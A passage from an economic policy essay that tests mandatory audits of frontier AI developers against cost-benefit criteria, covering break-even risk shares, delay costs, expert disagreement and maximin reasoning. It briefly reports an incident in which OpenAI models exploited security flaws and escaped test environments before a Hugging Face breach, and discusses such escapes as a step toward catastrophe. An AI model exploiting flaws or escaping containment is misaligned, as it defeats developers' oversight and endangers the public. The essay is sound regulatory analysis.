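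If the economic disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Audits that cause no delay would have to prevent a fifth of that loss for the rule to pass a cost-benefit test. If the audits do cause delay, the rule costs $2.2 billion a year and would fail the test even if they prevented the disaster altogether.

For the event with a million deaths, the audits need to lower the annual chance by only about 1 in 5,900 to cover their costs, including the cost of delay. That is impossible if the chance was only 1 in 10,000 to begin with.

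The recorded incidents hardly affect the result. At Forlini's figure of $7 million per investigation, the audits would have to prevent about 29 investigations a year to cover the compliance cost. At Cyentia's average loss, they would have to prevent eight intrusions, the number OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed.

### What developers would do anyway

Before the agency credits the audits with avoiding any losses, it has to estimate how careful developers would be without them. The Hugging Face breach shows the danger of assuming too much care. OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Delangue told Forlini that monitoring agents was "101" for a frontier developer. An analyst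 who had read only the company's safety policies might have thought that the precautions were working.

But the July record may overstate the future danger, because companies change after an incident. Anthropic, for example, plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company even if its rivals don't slow down, according to thezvi. If such voluntary steps reduced the annual chance of the $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.75%, the audits would have to prevent 27% of the remaining risk instead of 20%.

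If the evaluators already do some of the work the rule requires, the rule doesn't add the cost of that work either, as with the plants that had installed the required equipment before a rule took effect. But a developer can abandon a voluntary promise when competition gets tougher, so the agency could show one baseline in which companies keep their promises and another in which they don't.

### Whether audits prevent anything

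No direct evidence shows how much harm an audit of a frontier developer prevents. The agency could still split the question into parts, as NHTSA did for backup cameras:

effectiveness = share of the risk that comes from faults an auditor could see × share of those that the auditor finds × share that the developer fixes in time

If an auditor could see half of the dangerous faults and find half of those, and developers fixed 80% of what the auditor found, the audits would prevent 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20% of the risk. That is the break-even share for the $100 billion disaster if the audits cause no delay. If the three rates were 40%, 40% and 60%, the audits would prevent just under 10% of the risk and would not break even.

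Yearly audits look weakest on the first of these shares. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own written policies can find that nobody reads the monitoring alerts. But the warning signs at OpenAI appeared only weeks before the breach, so a yearly auditor could easily have arrived too early or too late. A new model may also have a dangerous ability that neither the company nor the auditor knows how to test for.

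Kierans and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where software must come with detailed documentation that outsiders check. They argue that this requirement has helped innovation by making legal liability more predictable, but they don't measure the effect. Aviation regulators also know much better what safe software looks like than AI regulators do, because they have decades of accidents and near misses to learn from. The comparison is better evidence that audits needn't cause ruinous delay than that they would prevent an AI disaster.

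### What a delay forgoes

The delay cost decides the result for the $100 billion disaster, so the agency should examine it as closely as the probability. Users who wait for a new model still have the old one. What they lose is the improvement:

delay cost = length of the delay × extra value of the new model over the old one

If the new models are worth $10 billion a year more to users than the old ones, holding them back for 73 days costs $2 billion. If the audits prevented half of the expected loss from the $100 billion disaster, they would save $0.5 billion a year, and a delay of more than about 11 days would make the rule cost more than it saves.

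Companies would probably offer their lost revenue as the measure of the loss. For scale, $2 billion is about an eighth of the $16.8 billion in revenue that thezvi reports for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026. But revenue is a poor guide to what society loses. Some customers keep paying for the old model, and others pay a rival, which is a transfer between companies. Anthropic's prospectus warns that holding back a model could weaken its competitive position, and most of that loss would be a rival's gain. Revenue can also understate the loss, because many users value a model at more than its price.

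Some of the benefits lost to a delay may be lives saved. If an earlier release would speed up medical research enough to save about 150 people a year, the value of those lives alone would account for the $2 billion. Jones cites his earlier finding that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks from AI if it reduces deaths from other causes.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan measures the cost of safety work by the services that customers lose. Gan models a developer that divides its computing among research to make models more capable, safety research, and serving customers. If the developer takes more computing for safety from its customers, they get less service now. If it takes the computing from capability research, better models arrive later, and that research also finishes later, so customers wait longer for the computing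 it uses.

Which source is cheaper therefore depends on how much of the freed computing customers could use. In Gan's main case, the developer should take the computing from customers if customers would have more than 63.5% of the total once capability research was finished. Otherwise, it should slow capability research as well.

In Gan's example, customers lose about two months' worth of service to delay during an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. With a danger that large, almost any delay in the audit example would be worthwhile. But Gan says these percentages come from judgments about risk and are not estimated probabilities.

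His model is more useful for showing how slower research affects safety. Safety researchers get more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but society is also exposed to existing models for longer. An agency that counts the cost of a delay should also count the delay's effect on risk.

### Harm abroad

American agencies report harm abroad separately from their main analysis. This matters little for backup cameras, but a pathogen or a computer attack can spread around the world. If the million deaths fell evenly across the world's population, about 40,000 of the victims would be American, and the loss in the main analysis would be $520 billion. The break-even cut in probability would rise to about 0.04 percentage points without the delay cost and 0.42 with it, roughly 25 times the figures in the table.

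Almost all of the avoided loss would then appear in the separate foreign figure. American companies and their users would pay for the audits, so an agency could reasonably ask whether other countries were sharing the cost. But it shouldn't conclude from the domestic figure alone that the rule does little good.

### Which probability to use

Experts disagree far more about the danger than about the costs. Their estimates of the danger also usually concern extinction within decades, whereas the audit example needs the annual chance of a smaller disaster. A 5% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.26% a year, and a 1% risk over ten years is about 0.1% a year. Smaller disasters should be more likely than extinction, but nobody knows by how much.

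The next table shows what share of the risk the audits must prevent at different starting points.

| Annual chance of the event | $100 billion disaster, compliance cost only | $100 billion disaster, with delay | One million deaths, compliance cost only | One million deaths, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 22% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 20% | Can't pass | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | Can't pass | Can't pass | 1.5% | 17% |
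| 0.01% | Can't pass | Can't pass | 15% | Can't pass |

An agency could also average the experts' estimates, but the highest ones would largely determine the result. Suppose half of the experts put the annual chance of the $100 billion disaster at 1% and half at 0.01%. The average is 0.505%, and the audits would have to prevent about 40% of the risk to cover their compliance cost. If the second group lowered its estimate a hundredfold, to one in a million, the average would barely change. The agency should therefore publish the result for each group along with the average.

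### When an invented probability can justify anything

An analyst can make almost any rule pass a cost-benefit test by counting a large enough loss. If AI killed all 340 million Americans, the loss at $13 million each would be about $4,400 trillion. The audits would cover their compliance cost by lowering the annual chance of that event by 1 in 22 million. Nobody can tell whether a rule does that, so a supporter can claim that it does. If the audits cost ten times as much, the supporter could claim a reduction of 1 in 2.2 million, and nobody could check that either.

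An opponent of the audits can use the same arithmetic. The audits could delay careful developers and let a careless one take the lead. If that raised the annual chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, the harm would outweigh the benefit of a 1 in 22 million cut. The result then depends on which of two tiny, made-up numbers is larger.

Supporters answer that leaving the catastrophe out of the analysis values it at zero. The appeals court that rejected NHTSA's fuel economy analysis in 2008 made the same point about carbon dioxide, finding that the value of reducing emissions was uncertain but "certainly not zero". This reply is correct but incomplete. A review that counted only the $7 million investigation and the other recorded incidents would reject the audits by assuming that a catastrophe can't happen because none has happened yet.

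The reply justifies including the catastrophe but doesn't justify any particular probability. Besides a number, an agency can require an explanation of how the disaster would happen and at which step an auditor would interrupt it, with evidence for as many of the steps as possible. It can apply the same standard to claims that the rule would increase the risk. The Hugging Face breach is some evidence for one early step, because it shows that agents can leave a test environment and that a developer can miss the signs. It is much weaker evidence on whether such an escape could kill a million people.

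### Deciding without a probability

Publishing ranges and break-even figures for the audit rule would settle part of the argument and show people who still disagree which number they disagree about. If the audits cause no delay, people who put the annual chance of an event with a million deaths at 0.1% or more should support them, unless they think audits prevent less than 1.5% of the risk. People who worry only about $100 billion disasters should oppose any version that delays models by months.

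In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), the law professor Cass Sunstein argues that regulators should normally compare expected costs and benefits, but may sometimes choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a principle known as maximin. He thinks the case for maximin is strongest when regulators can't assign probabilities, the worst outcome would be catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't cost too much. He doesn't recommend it for ordinary risks, because people who always guarded against the worst would give up a great deal to avoid unlikely dangers.

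The condition about cost helps answer the objection from invented probabilities, since it rules out spending most of a country's income on an imagined threat. Audits costing $0.2 billion a year easily meet this condition, and at $2.2 billion they probably still do. But maximin applied strictly doesn't favor audits. They make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out, so the worst outcome with audits is the same catastrophe plus the cost of the audits. Maximin supports measures that remove the worst outcome or limit its size, such as keeping untested agents off any network connected to the outside world.

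A related method, minimax regret, does favor the audits. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in hindsight. If audits would have prevented the $100 billion disaster, going without them leaves a regret of $99.8 billion. If they would have made no difference, having them leaves a regret of $0.2 billion. The method selects the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is to require the audits. Gan uses it to choose a rule for a regulator who doesn't yet know how well safety research works. But because the method ignores probability, it would also favor audits against a disaster with a one in a billion chance. It needs something like Sunstein's conditions to exclude such cases.

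The agency could also start with a limited rule and review it later. Suppose it required audits only at the five largest developers, for two years, at a cost of $0.1 billion a year. The absence of a disaster would prove almost nothing, because a disaster with a 1% annual chance has a 98% chance of not occurring in two years. But the agency would learn how many serious faults the auditors found that the developers had missed, how many of those the developers fixed, and how many days the audits delayed each release. Those figures would replace most of the guesses about effectiveness and delay, but not the guess about the probability of a disaster.

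Starting small is also risky if the danger comes early. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology when its harms are irreversible. By the same logic, it is safer for an agency to start with a strict rule and relax it later, because it can end a costly audit after two years but can't undo a catastrophe. The law should then set a review date and specify in advance which results would end the audits, such as long delays with few faults found. Otherwise the agency could keep a useless rule indefinitely by crediting it with preventing a disaster.
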